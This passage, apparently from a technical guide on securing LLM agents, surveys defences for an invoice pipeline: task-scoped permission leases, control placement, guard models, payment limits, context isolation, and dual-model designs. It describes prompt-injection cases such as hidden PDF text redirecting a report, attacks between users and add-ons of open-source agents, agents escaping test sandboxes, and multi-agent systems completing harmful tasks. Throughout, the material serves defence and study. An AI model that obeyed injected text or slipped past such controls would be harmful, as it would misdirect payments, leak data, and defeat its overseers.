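Several parties usually have to cooperate to check an agent's actions. The company that builds the agent software has to attach permissions to tasks rather than to the agent's account, and check each call before it runs. The company that uses the agent sets the limits, decides which actions need a person's approval, and makes sure the agent does not run with administrator rights. A cloud provider supplies the isolated environments. When a company installs an open-source agent on its own machines, it has to do most of this work itself, because the developer has no control over how the company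 sets up the agent.

### Which source may fill which field

Creating permissions for single tasks is easy in the invoice pipeline because every task has the same form. A general assistant takes requests in free text, so someone or something has to work out what each request allows. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes a system for this purpose, IntentCap, which creates short-lived permissions called *leases*.

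In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets, and post one report in a named project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hidden text in a PDF names a different project, and the agent posts the report there. A list of permitted tools does not prevent this, because the agent needs the posting tool to do what the user asked. The agent can make the same error without an attacker if it mistakes a table heading for the project's name.

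IntentCap divides the agent's context into four sources and lets each fill only certain fields of a lease:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen files, the permitted destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | The steps to follow |
| Tool descriptions | The form of the call and the credentials it uses |
| Results that come back while the agent works | Observed values, such as the numbers in a table |

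The system works in five steps:

1. Code labels each piece of text by its origin.
2. Code reads the user's explicit choices, such as selected files and named destinations. These are the most that any lease can allow.
3. A language model drafts a lease within those limits. The lease names the tool, the arguments, the number of uses and an expiry.
4. Before the action takes effect, a checker written as ordinary code tests whether each field came from the right source. For the project's name, the draft has to point to the words in the user's request that it copied. A name from the PDF has no such words behind it, so the checker refuses the call.
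5. The checker records the use. A lease for one report expires after the first.

The model only makes proposals, so even an injection that controls it completely cannot expand what the user authorised. Some other designs fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, whereas IntentCap lets the agent keep planning and restricts what each text can influence.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four public test collections, and the checker wrongly allowed none of them. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted text, the checker allowed 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging only two of the sources let through between 43% and 50%. Most of the checker's protection therefore comes from keeping the sources separate.

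These results are preliminary. If the 3,746 events were a random sample of future attacks, zero errors would put the true error rate below 0.08% with 95% confidence. But the events were recorded in older tests, and no attacker tried to get past IntentCap itself. An attacker might, for example, try to make the code in the first step mislabel a text. The prototype does not let text of unclear origin, such as a document the user has pasted in, choose a destination or supply an approval. Zheng and colleagues leave the success rate of complete attacks, attacks adapted to IntentCap, and the delay IntentCap adds to future work.

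In the invoice pipeline, nobody types a request for each invoice, so the company's policy and records would have to take the place of a user's request. The bank account would come only from the supplier file, so a line in the email such as "Please use our new bank details below" would have no effect on the payment, whoever wrote it. The total would still have to come from the email, because it appears nowhere else in this pipeline.

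### What a control can read from where it sits

These checks apply only to actions that reach them, and an agent can act by many routes. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes in nine families, including calls to tool servers, programs the agent starts, direct network connections, and work it hands to another agent or schedules for later. They compared eight designs. One has no control, and the other seven place the control at a gateway between the agent and its tools, inside the agent's own software, or in the operating system's kernel.

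| Position of the control | Routes it always checks | Routes that depend on the set-up | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (three designs) | 1 to 3 | 3 or 4 | The full content of each request |
| Inside the agent's software (three designs) | 5 | 1 | The arguments, and in two designs the tool's name and the session |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | File names, network addresses and the history of each program |

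Two of the gateway designs also block direct network connections without examining them. The five routes that escape every control above the kernel still do so when those controls are combined. Adding a basic gateway to a check inside the agent's software gives the checks more information but does not increase the number of routes they are guaranteed to cover.

A kernel control covers far more routes than a gateway but has much less information about each action. It can record that a program connected to the accounting system's address, but not whether the payment was for 1,250 or 12,500 euros. It also records the activity of programs unrelated to the agent, so someone has to work out which events belong to which task. A gateway can compare the amount with the order, but only for calls that pass through it.

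Most of the table comes from analysis. To test that analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions, which use only 4 of the 15 routes, and compared each control's log with a separate record of what the kernel observed. The software replayed the same actions each time, without a language model. For those four routes, the position of the control determined what it checked, as the analysis predicted. But the kernel figure of 13 is what the position allows, and a real product may check fewer. ActPlane, the one kernel control they tested, checked only 7 of the 15 actions, missing all seven tool calls and one network message. It also ran on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

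The study measured only whether each action reached a control, not whether the control then made the right decision.

The 15 routes matter less for payments, because every route to a payment ends at the accounting system if only that system has the bank credentials. A check there covers payments from both the proper tool and a program that the agent wrote. Many other actions have no such common end point. A file that leaves the company can go to any address on the internet, so a developer also has to close off network access.

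Closing a sandbox is harder than it sounds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported cases in which agents under test reached outside systems because the test environment was less closed than its operators believed. Before each run, software by Toyoda and colleagues attempts an action that the policy forbids, and the run begins only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. The same precaution would suit any sandbox. A developer can test each network address that the agent must not reach, and repeat the test after every change to the system.

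### Using a language model to judge a call

Some rules about actions, such as "Do not email a customer's details to anyone who does not need them", cannot be written as code. A developer might instead ask a second language model to judge the relevant calls before they run. Two studies from 2026 measured how much this helps, and in both, the people who built the guard also tested it.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes mainly from Vectara, a company that sells an agent platform. It contains 580 tasks for agents in customer service, email, calendars and similar work, with simulated tools that sometimes return errors, incomplete data or injected instructions. An agent passes a task if its answer is right and its tool calls match a reference sequence. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, passed about 74% of the tasks without guardrails.

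They then added three guardrails, which run before each tool call:

- one checks that the arguments fit the tool's schema and make sense in context;
- one checks whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs;
- one looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

If any check finds a fault, the agent receives an explanation and tries again, up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the software blocks the call and alerts a person. The guardrails raised the pass rates of the six models by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the rates by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and helped less than the guardrails for every model.

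With the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 on one platform passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without them and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed, a net gain of 28 tasks.

The figure of 2 in 429 is imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks, ran all three guardrails and judged the results. Its judgements agreed with people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases. At that rate, it would misjudge about 29 of the 429 tasks, far more than the 2 new failures it found. A mistake made by both the guardrail and the judge would also count as a success. The test also excluded tasks with several equally good solutions. In real work, a guardrail that expects one sequence of calls may block a sensible alternative.

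In their count of errors, 46% to 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures came from leaving out a required call, as did about 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's. A rule that forbids certain calls cannot catch a missing one, but the developer can often make a later call conditional on the required one. In the invoice pipeline, code can block the call that prepares a payment unless the log contains the matcher's approval of that invoice.

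Naik and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 78.2% of tasks that offered a single tool and 62.3% of those that offered seven. This suggests that a short tool list may reduce mistakes as well as limit their effects, though the tasks with more tools may also have been harder in other ways.

A guard can judge either what the agent writes or the call it is about to make. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared the two approaches using a guard from their own company, Responsible AI Labs. They gave four models 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. Three people had agreed on which actions were unsafe. The table shows how often each model went ahead with an unsafe call.

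| What the guard judged | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| The agent's text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| The tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| The tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Judging the call instead of the text made little difference on average. If both methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 8.1% and 7.7% would appear about three times in four (p = 0.744). The per-model rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 unsafe scenarios per model, or 1,000 in each row. If so, the gap is four runs. The paper's headline 33% reduction in unsafe calls compares the last row with the first, so it includes the effect of letting the agent revise its plan.

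The averages hide large differences between models. Judging the text worked best for Claude, which rarely made a call that it had refused in writing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better when the guard judged the call. GPT-5.3 made more unsafe calls than GPT-5.2 under every condition, although its written answers had scored better in a separate test. Verma and colleagues suggest that its training for programming work made it more likely to use tools in general. Developers should therefore compare both methods on the model they intend to use, and again when they change it.

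The guard wrongly stopped about 2% of safe calls, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. But two thirds of the unsafe calls remained even with the best version. For system administration, the rate of unsafe calls fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%. A company that can state its rule exactly should not rely on a guard like this one to enforce it.

### A payment limit and a fixed list of payees

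Suppose the accounting system enforces the company's payment policy, which allows payments only to bank accounts on file and only up to the amount remaining on the order. A clerk must also approve any payment above 5,000 euros.

An invoice for 1,250 euros arrives for an order with 4,000 euros left. The email also mentions an earlier balance of 3,400 euros, which the company has already paid. These are some of the calls that the agent might make:

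| Call | Result | Correct payment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 euros to the account on file | Allowed | Yes |
| 1,250 euros to a new account from the email | Blocked | No |
| 12,500 euros to the account on file | Blocked | No |
| 3,400 euros to the account on file | Allowed | No |
| 1.25 euros to the account on file | Allowed | No |

The last two calls satisfy every rule. Because the accounting system checks every payment, code enforces these rules exactly, in the sense of Amer and colleagues' theorem on monitors. But the rules only limit the size of a payment and don't check that the amount is correct, so any amount from one cent to 4,000 euros passes. The largest possible overpayment on this invoice is 2,750 euros. The money would go to a real supplier, so the company could probably recover it unless the supplier inflated the invoice on purpose.

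The clerk doesn't review this invoice, because 3,400 euros is below the 5,000-euro limit. A limit below 3,400 euros would catch this error but give the clerk more work. If 60 of 1,000 monthly invoices exceed 5,000 euros and 400 exceed 1,000 euros, lowering the limit from 5,000 to 1,000 euros adds 340 reviews a month.

A limit also has to count payments together. If the agent makes two calls of 3,400 euros at once, and code compares each with the 4,000 euros left before recording either, both pass and overspend the order by 2,800 euros. The accounting system has to check the amount and subtract it from the order in a single step that no other payment can interrupt. IntentCap's checker likewise tests a lease and records its use in one step. When Zheng and colleagues split this record across several independent checks, those checks wrongly allowed 5 of 7 multi-step test workflows.

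OWASP lists logging and hourly limits on the number of actions as measures that reduce damage without preventing it. They work well for this company because payments go out only with the next bank batch, so someone who notices an unusual number of payments in the afternoon can cancel them before the evening.

The best way to catch a wrong amount is to calculate the right one from another source. If the order is for 100 boxes at 12.50 euros each and the warehouse has recorded the arrival of 100 boxes, code can calculate that the company owes 1,250 euros and refuse any other amount. The email then only starts the process. The clerk would have to handle every invoice with a delivery charge or a changed price, and a mistake in the warehouse's count would make the payment wrong. This check is also impossible for services such as repairs, which have no delivery to count, so code can only enforce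 the upper limit on those invoices.

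## Limiting what a component sees

The check on the bank account works because the supplier file holds the right answer. No such record exists for most of what a component might write, so developers also restrict what the component reads. A component cannot disclose information it never received or be steered by text it never read, and it has less irrelevant material to distract it. Protection against disclosure and steering can be exact, like a check written as code. The effect on accuracy varies with the model and the text, so developers have to measure it.

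### Why missing text is an exact limit

A model computes its output from its weights (the numbers that training fixed), its context and the random choices made during generation. Suppose the extractor reads an email from one supplier, and *s* is the price the company pays a competing supplier. If *s* had no influence on the weights or on the context *c*, then for every possible output *y*

P(y | c, s) = P(y | c).

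The output has the same distribution whatever the price is, so nobody can learn the price from it. The extractor might still write a number equal to the price, but only by coincidence. The equation also holds if *s* is a malicious email that the component never received, so that email cannot steer the component. A classifier can't guarantee this, because some wording may always get past it.

The condition on *c* is stricter than it looks. The context includes whatever memory, tool results and summaries the software loads, and any of these can carry *s* in another form:

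- A component saves a note to a memory that other components share, and the extractor's software loads that note a week later.
- The payment agent looks up a supplier's account, and the result includes a remarks field into which a clerk once pasted part of an email.
- A component that has read both suppliers' prices writes in a summary that one is 12% dearer. Anyone who gets hold of the summary and one of the prices can work out the other.

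A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to list everything that writes into a component's context, and then everything that those sources read.

### How far current agents isolate contexts

Many agents have no such limits. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and accept add-ons from other developers. They compared these agents with an operating system, which gives each program its own memory and lets programs exchange data only through defined channels. In the agents, the results of successive tool calls all went into one context, where a faulty or malicious result could affect the next call. None of the four had a deliberate policy for isolating contexts, though some isolation happened by accident when the software summarised a context that had grown too long.

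The researchers also attacked the agents, mostly in their recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| What the attack achieved | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user read another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One user changed another user's data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One user listed the accounts of others | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
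| An add-on read another add-on's private log | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| An add-on wrote into the agent's memory | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

The table shows what is possible, but three tries are too few to show how often an attack would work. Most of the tests used one open model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most still worked, though some needed rewording. GPT-5.5 did not reveal another user's data within the test's token budget. That result depends on the model's behaviour, since the agent could still access the other user's data.

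One proposal is to give each tool call its own context, with only the data that the operation needs and defined channels for input and output. Each user would also get a separate session store and workspace. In an invoice pipeline with 300 suppliers, the equivalent is a new context for each invoice. If a single long-running agent handled every supplier, an email from one would still be in its context when it paid the next.

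### Ways to shrink a context

*Selecting passages* is the most common method. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same with the question, then puts only the passages with the closest embeddings into the context. In the invoice pipeline, ordinary code can use simpler rules, such as "this email and its attachment".

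Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply selection to a chatbot that must answer questions about medicines using only the official leaflet. A model finds the relevant parts of the leaflet, and the software shows the user only those parts, word for word. A manipulative question can still affect which parts the model picks, so the answer could leave out a warning. In a friendlier version, the model summarises the selected parts without seeing the question.

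*Redacting fields* removes values that a component does not need. A booking assistant that looks for free time in a calendar needs the start and end of each event but not its description, where another person could have hidden an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore withhold the descriptions. If the data is already in separate fields, code can remove exactly the right ones. In free text, software first has to find the names and numbers to remove, and it will miss some.

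*Dropping the user's message* is what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the context-minimization pattern. Their example is a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to get a large discount:

1. The model translates the customer's message into a database query, for example for the latest offers.
2. Software runs the query.
3. Software removes the customer's message from the context.
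4. The model writes its reply from the query results.

The customer's text can affect which offers come back, but it is no longer in the model's context when the model describes them. It can influence the description only through the query. If the query format had a field for a discount, the customer's text could fill that field, so the developer has to keep the format narrow.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a medical chatbot to show how far a component's view can be limited. The chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis that comes back.

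| What the model can read when it explains the diagnosis | What a manipulative message can still affect | What the patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's messages, the summary and the diagnosis | The explanation, directly | Nothing |
| The summary and the diagnosis | The summary, and through it the explanation | Any reply to points the summary left out |
| The diagnosis alone | The summary that the database or doctor receives | Any reply to what the patient said |
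| The diagnosis, and a symptom form with no free text | The entries in the form | Symptoms that the form has no place for |

The form gives strong protection with little loss, as long as symptoms fit a rigid format. A patient can still report false symptoms, as they could to a doctor.

*Fresh contexts for sub-agents* are the strictest way to limit what a component sees. An *orchestrator* is a component that breaks a task into parts and hands them to other components, the sub-agents. In the main systems that Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built for *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, each handover creates a new context whose only message is the instruction that the orchestrator wrote. The sub-agent doesn't see the original request, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other components' outputs unless the orchestrator copies them in.

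Developers also use these techniques just to keep contexts short. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) lists isolation alongside reduction, which cuts or summarises the history, and offloading, which moves tool results into files and leaves a reference to each file in the context. Offloading does not limit what an agent can disclose, because the agent can still open the files.

Rewriting a context also takes time. A server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, but when text near the start of the context changes, the results after that point can't be reused. The server has to process the text from there again before the model can continue. Pan and colleagues prepared the rewritten version in the background, which shortened the wait for the first new token by a factor of up to 11.9.

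### Permission to read and permission to pass on

Some components need a sensitive value to do their job. A payment agent must read a supplier's bank account number to pay the supplier, but it should not put that number in an email to someone else. Ordinary tool permissions do not enforce this restriction, because they control which tools an agent may call, not which values it may pass to them.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether instructions in the prompt can enforce this difference. They gave five models the routine task of drafting a product offer as a tool call and included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The models could read these values but were not authorised to put them into the call. In most sessions, the context also contained an untrusted memo that described the values as necessary for the task, with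 varying degrees of pressure. The researchers varied how clearly the prompt stated the restriction and counted the sessions in which at least one protected value appeared in the call.

| Restriction stated in the prompt | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little data as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 30 |
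| Do not send these four fields | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 14 of 30 |
| The same, tied to purpose and destination, and placed above any memo | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 8 of 30 |

All of the improvement from stronger wording in the last column comes from the DeepSeek models. The Claude models disclosed about as often under the strictest rule as with no rule. When a model disclosed anything, it usually disclosed most of the profile, with an average of 3.25 of the four values.

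The numbers are small, and the study used one artificial task with a single run for each combination of model, rule and pressure. The disclosure count for the Claude models may be too low, because Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a readable call in only 14 of its 24 sessions and the study counted the other ten as sessions without disclosure. Nothing left the researchers' computer, so the study measured what models tried to send.

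Reading the models' written replies would not have reliably caught the disclosures. Dong and colleagues searched the replies for wording that acknowledged the restriction and then made an exception to it. The DeepSeek models disclosed values in 26 sessions but never used such wording, so a check has to examine the values in the call.

The researchers propose a monitor that does this with ordinary code. For each value in a call, it looks up where the value came from and checks whether the current purpose, destination and field are permitted. IntentCap's leases control which source may fill a field, and this monitor also controls where a value may go. In a small local test with prepared calls, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and passed the 3 permitted ones. It recognises exact copies of a value and conversions that a developer has registered, such as income to customer tier, but not paraphrases.

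A component that never receives the value doesn't need the monitor. If a separate component writes emails to suppliers and the software never gives it a bank account number, no memo can make it reveal one. The developer then needs the monitor only for the payment agent.

### What long and irrelevant context does to accuracy

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of a long context, and often overlooked it in the middle. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells a database for retrieving passages, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

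A more recent paper, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), suggests that the kind of extra text matters more than the amount, at least when the task is to find a fact. Liu tested five small open models. With neutral filler around the fact, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, for one model at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With statements in the same format as the fact instead of filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Length explained at most 8% of the variation in the models' loss.

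The way a model uses its context suggests why. At each step, the model gives every earlier token an *attention weight*, which determines how much that token contributes to the next one. The model computes these weights from scores with the same kind of formula that turns scores into token probabilities, so they add up to one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the passage with the right total has a score of 10 and 1,000 neutral passages each have a score of 0. The right passage's share of the weight is

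e^10 / (e^10 + 1,000 × e^0) = 22,026 / 23,026 ≈ 96%.

Adding one look-alike passage that also scores 10 lowers the share to 49%, and adding a second lowers it to 33%. A thousand irrelevant passages do less harm than one that resembles the answer. Real models compute many sets of weights in many layers, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With 50 distracting statements in the context, accuracy was 100% when none closely resembled the evidence, 67% when one did, and 33% when two did. These percentages appear to come from only 15 trials per setting.

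Filtering out only some misleading documents may do little to improve accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, accuracy dropped sharply with the first small share of misleading documents and then levelled off. Removing them helped substantially only when almost none were left. Selecting passages by their similarity to the question makes it harder to remove nearly all of them, because the closest passages include those most easily confused with the answer.

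Researchers still disagree about whether input length alone hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. Placing the evidence directly before the question did not prevent the drop. The paper suggests having the model recite the evidence before it starts on the problem.

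Liu disputes the method behind this claim, in which the software masks the filler so that the model cannot attend to it. In Liu's retrieval test, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it, so the masking seems to have caused the loss. But when Liu ran the masked version on MMLU, a set of exam questions, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, as the original claim would predict. Length may therefore matter for tasks that need reasoning even if it hardly matters for finding a fact. Liu's conclusion covers only retrieval by small models.

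The effect of irrelevant context depended on the task in other tests too. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that it clearly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, but had little effect on SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage. Training can reduce the harm. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model scored 30–40% lower on factual questions when given documents that did not contain the answer than when given no documents. Training on such examples reduced the drop to 10%.

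Shortening a context can remove something the component needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared simple cutting with a method that removes only irrelevant material, on models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On every benchmark, the two methods led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about whether less context helps. Finding no improvement after cutting a context to a fixed length therefore doesn't show that the removed text was harmless.

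A thread of old invoices from the same supplier is much more likely to cause an extractor error than a page of legal notices under the email. The old invoices have the same layout as the current one but different totals and order numbers. The developer should therefore remove all the old invoices first.

### When a component sees only a fragment

A component with a narrow context may not be able to tell what the whole task is for. Hagag and colleagues measured how this affects requests that a model should refuse. They gave GPT-4o three existing sets of harmful tasks in several arrangements: BrowserART (100 web browser tasks), RedCode-Gen (160 coding tasks), and OS-Harm (44 desktop tasks). In these tasks, a malicious user asks for something such as a fraudulent email or malware. The prompts contained no safety rules, so any refusal came from the model's training.

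In one group of designs, an orchestrator worked with a single *executor* that could take every kind of action. In another, it worked with two to four *specialists*, each limited to certain actions, such as clicking or filling in boxes. Other designs had four specialists and no orchestrator. The specialists worked either in a chain, each passing its result to the next, or as peers that could delegate to one another.

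| Design, with GPT-4o | BrowserART: harmful tasks completed | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general goal | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
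| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No design was safest on every benchmark. On BrowserART, the systems with one executor completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent, while those with an orchestrator and specialists completed about three to four times as many. On RedCode-Gen, every system with several components was less safe than the single agent, and the chain was the least safe. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order (design, code, review, test) resembles ordinary engineering, so a harmful request looks like a normal specification when it reaches the later components.

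Small differences in the table mean little. With 100 tasks per design, the gap between 10% and 5% could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap between 10% and 38%. Each OS-Harm task counts for 2.3 points, so the gap between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks. Language models also judged the outcomes, and although the researchers reviewed the judgements by hand and corrected errors, a final check of 10% of the remaining logs still found discrepancies in 7% of them.

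Tests on ordinary tasks would not have revealed the problem. On harmless browser tasks, the single agent succeeded 92.9% of the time, the system with two specialists 95.2%, and the one with four 97.6%.

The narrow context explains only part of the result. A specialist told to fill in one box can't see that the finished email is a fraud. But the orchestrator received the whole request, and it also refused less often when it had two specialists. At the planning stage, GPT-4o refused 75% of the BrowserART tasks as a single agent, 94% as an orchestrator with one executor and a general goal, and 40% as an orchestrator with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues describe a gap in responsibility, in which the orchestrator divides up the work without judging it and no agent assesses the whole task.

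The shared-memory tests also suggest that more context is not enough. Every component could read the others' actions, observations and reasoning. If missing context were the whole cause, harmful completions should have fallen, but they did not.

| Design, with GPT-4o | Benchmark | Private contexts | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and four specialists | BrowserART | 31.0% | 33.0% |
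| | RedCode-Gen | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| | OS-Harm | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists as peers | BrowserART | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| | RedCode-Gen | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| | OS-Harm | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Only the peers on RedCode-Gen improved. Shared information may help a component recognise a harmful task, but it can also help the system complete one. The shared history is a record of steps, which may not show the user's aim as clearly as the original request does. In a milder version of the test, each component could read only its own earlier reasoning. This restriction was no more reliable, and the peers' rate on BrowserART rose from 7% to 11%.

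The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. These are the shares of harmful BrowserART tasks that each model completed:

| Model | Single agent | Orchestrator and one executor (general goal) | Orchestrator and two specialists | Orchestrator and four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
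| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 21% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 29% | 42% | 35% |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 1.2% of the RedCode-Gen tasks under any design, but a system can also cause harm in tasks it doesn't complete. When an orchestrator gave a GPT-5.4 executor a detailed plan on BrowserART, the system completed 3% of the tasks and took at least one harmful action in another 25%, compared with 0% and 3% for the single agent. On OS-Harm, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the tasks as a single agent, 15.9% with one executor and 6.8% with four specialists. Shared memory lowered its BrowserART rate with four specialists from 3% to 1%, but raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 37% to 41% and Llama's from 35% to 45%.

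The study covers only malicious users, not prompt injection, which fresh contexts are meant to help prevent. None of the systems had guardrails, and a classifier that reads the whole request before the orchestrator divides it might remove much of the difference between designs. Hagag and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the system they deploy, because a model that refuses a request on its own may help complete it as part of a larger system.

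### Smaller contexts in the invoice pipeline

The invoice pipeline can use narrow contexts throughout. Each one removes a risk and also some information that a clerk would have used:

| Component | What it receives | What it can no longer leak or be steered by | What it can no longer notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | One email and its attachment | Other suppliers' prices, instructions in earlier emails | A separate email that withdraws the invoice |
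| Matcher | The goods listed on the invoice and on the order | Bank accounts, the body of the email | A line in the email saying that the goods are substitutes |
| Payment agent | The extracted fields, the matcher's verdict and any note from the clerk | The body of the email | Wording in the email that a clerk would find suspicious |

The isolation is incomplete in two places. The matcher reads descriptions of goods that the supplier writes, and these could contain instructions. The clerk's note can also quote the supplier's email, which puts the supplier's text in the payment agent's context.

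Suppose a supplier sends an invoice on Monday and writes on Tuesday that the goods never left the warehouse. If each email gets its own context, the extractor reads Monday's invoice correctly, the matcher finds that the goods match the order, and the payment agent pays for goods that never shipped, even though every component has done its job. Giving the extractor the whole correspondence would let it see Tuesday's email, but would also expose it to old invoices that look like the current one and to any instructions in the thread.

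A developer can get most of the wider view without returning to one large context. Code can hold an invoice until the warehouse has recorded a delivery. A separate component can read the extracted fields of all recent invoices from one supplier and flag combinations that make no sense, such as two invoices with different numbers for the same goods. It receives fields instead of emails, which leaves little room for injected instructions. Its only tool refers cases to the clerk, so its mistakes waste the clerk's time but don't lose the company money.

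The results on harmful tasks matter most for the dishonest clerk, who is a user of the system. Suppose the developer adds an orchestrator that reads the clerk's note and passes the payment agent only a short instruction, such as "prepare the payment for this order". The payment agent might have refused if it had read the whole note, but it has little reason to refuse the short instruction. Either way, the accounting system's check blocks a payment to the clerk's friend.

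## Separating the component that reads from the component that acts

The payment agent in the invoice pipeline never receives a supplier's email, but the email can still influence a payment through the fields the extractor passes on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that untrusted text must not trigger a consequential action (one with harmful effects on the system or its surroundings), so this principle applies to those fields too. It also covers what the agent writes. For example, a reply must not contain a link that leaks private data, or text that changes how another agent behaves later.

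### Five designs, from strictest to loosest

An *action selector* is a model that translates a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only retrieve a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text in the shop's records cannot steer the model because the model never reads it. But the developer has to think of every command in advance. For an assistant that sorts a user's files by subject, the design gives up most of the benefit of a language model, because the model never reads the files.

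In the *map-reduce* design, a separate model call reads each document and can return only a restricted answer. If the task is to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, each call reads one file and answers only yes or no, and a second step sends the files marked yes. At worst, a malicious file will be counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by planting a real invoice. The second step can be ordinary code or another model, but the protection is lost if that model opens the files, because it then reads any malicious instructions in them.

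Some tasks need more than a yes or no. The *dual model* design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two components. The *privileged* component plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* component reads untrusted text but has no tools. They exchange values by reference:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find an email address in a document.
2. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
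3. The privileged model calls the email tool with VAR1 as the recipient.
4. The software replaces VAR1 with the stored address just before the tool runs.

The document cannot give the privileged model instructions, but it can still determine the stored value, so the address may belong to an attacker. If the quarantined model drafts a reply and has received private data, an injection can also make it hide that data in the draft.

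In the *code-then-execute* design, the privileged model writes a complete program before any component reads untrusted data. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to John. Text in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The privileged model also has to write code that processes a tool's output without having seen any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions in two test collections did not state the format of the results, and that agents of this kind needed that information to work reasonably well. It has to be added only once for each set of tools.

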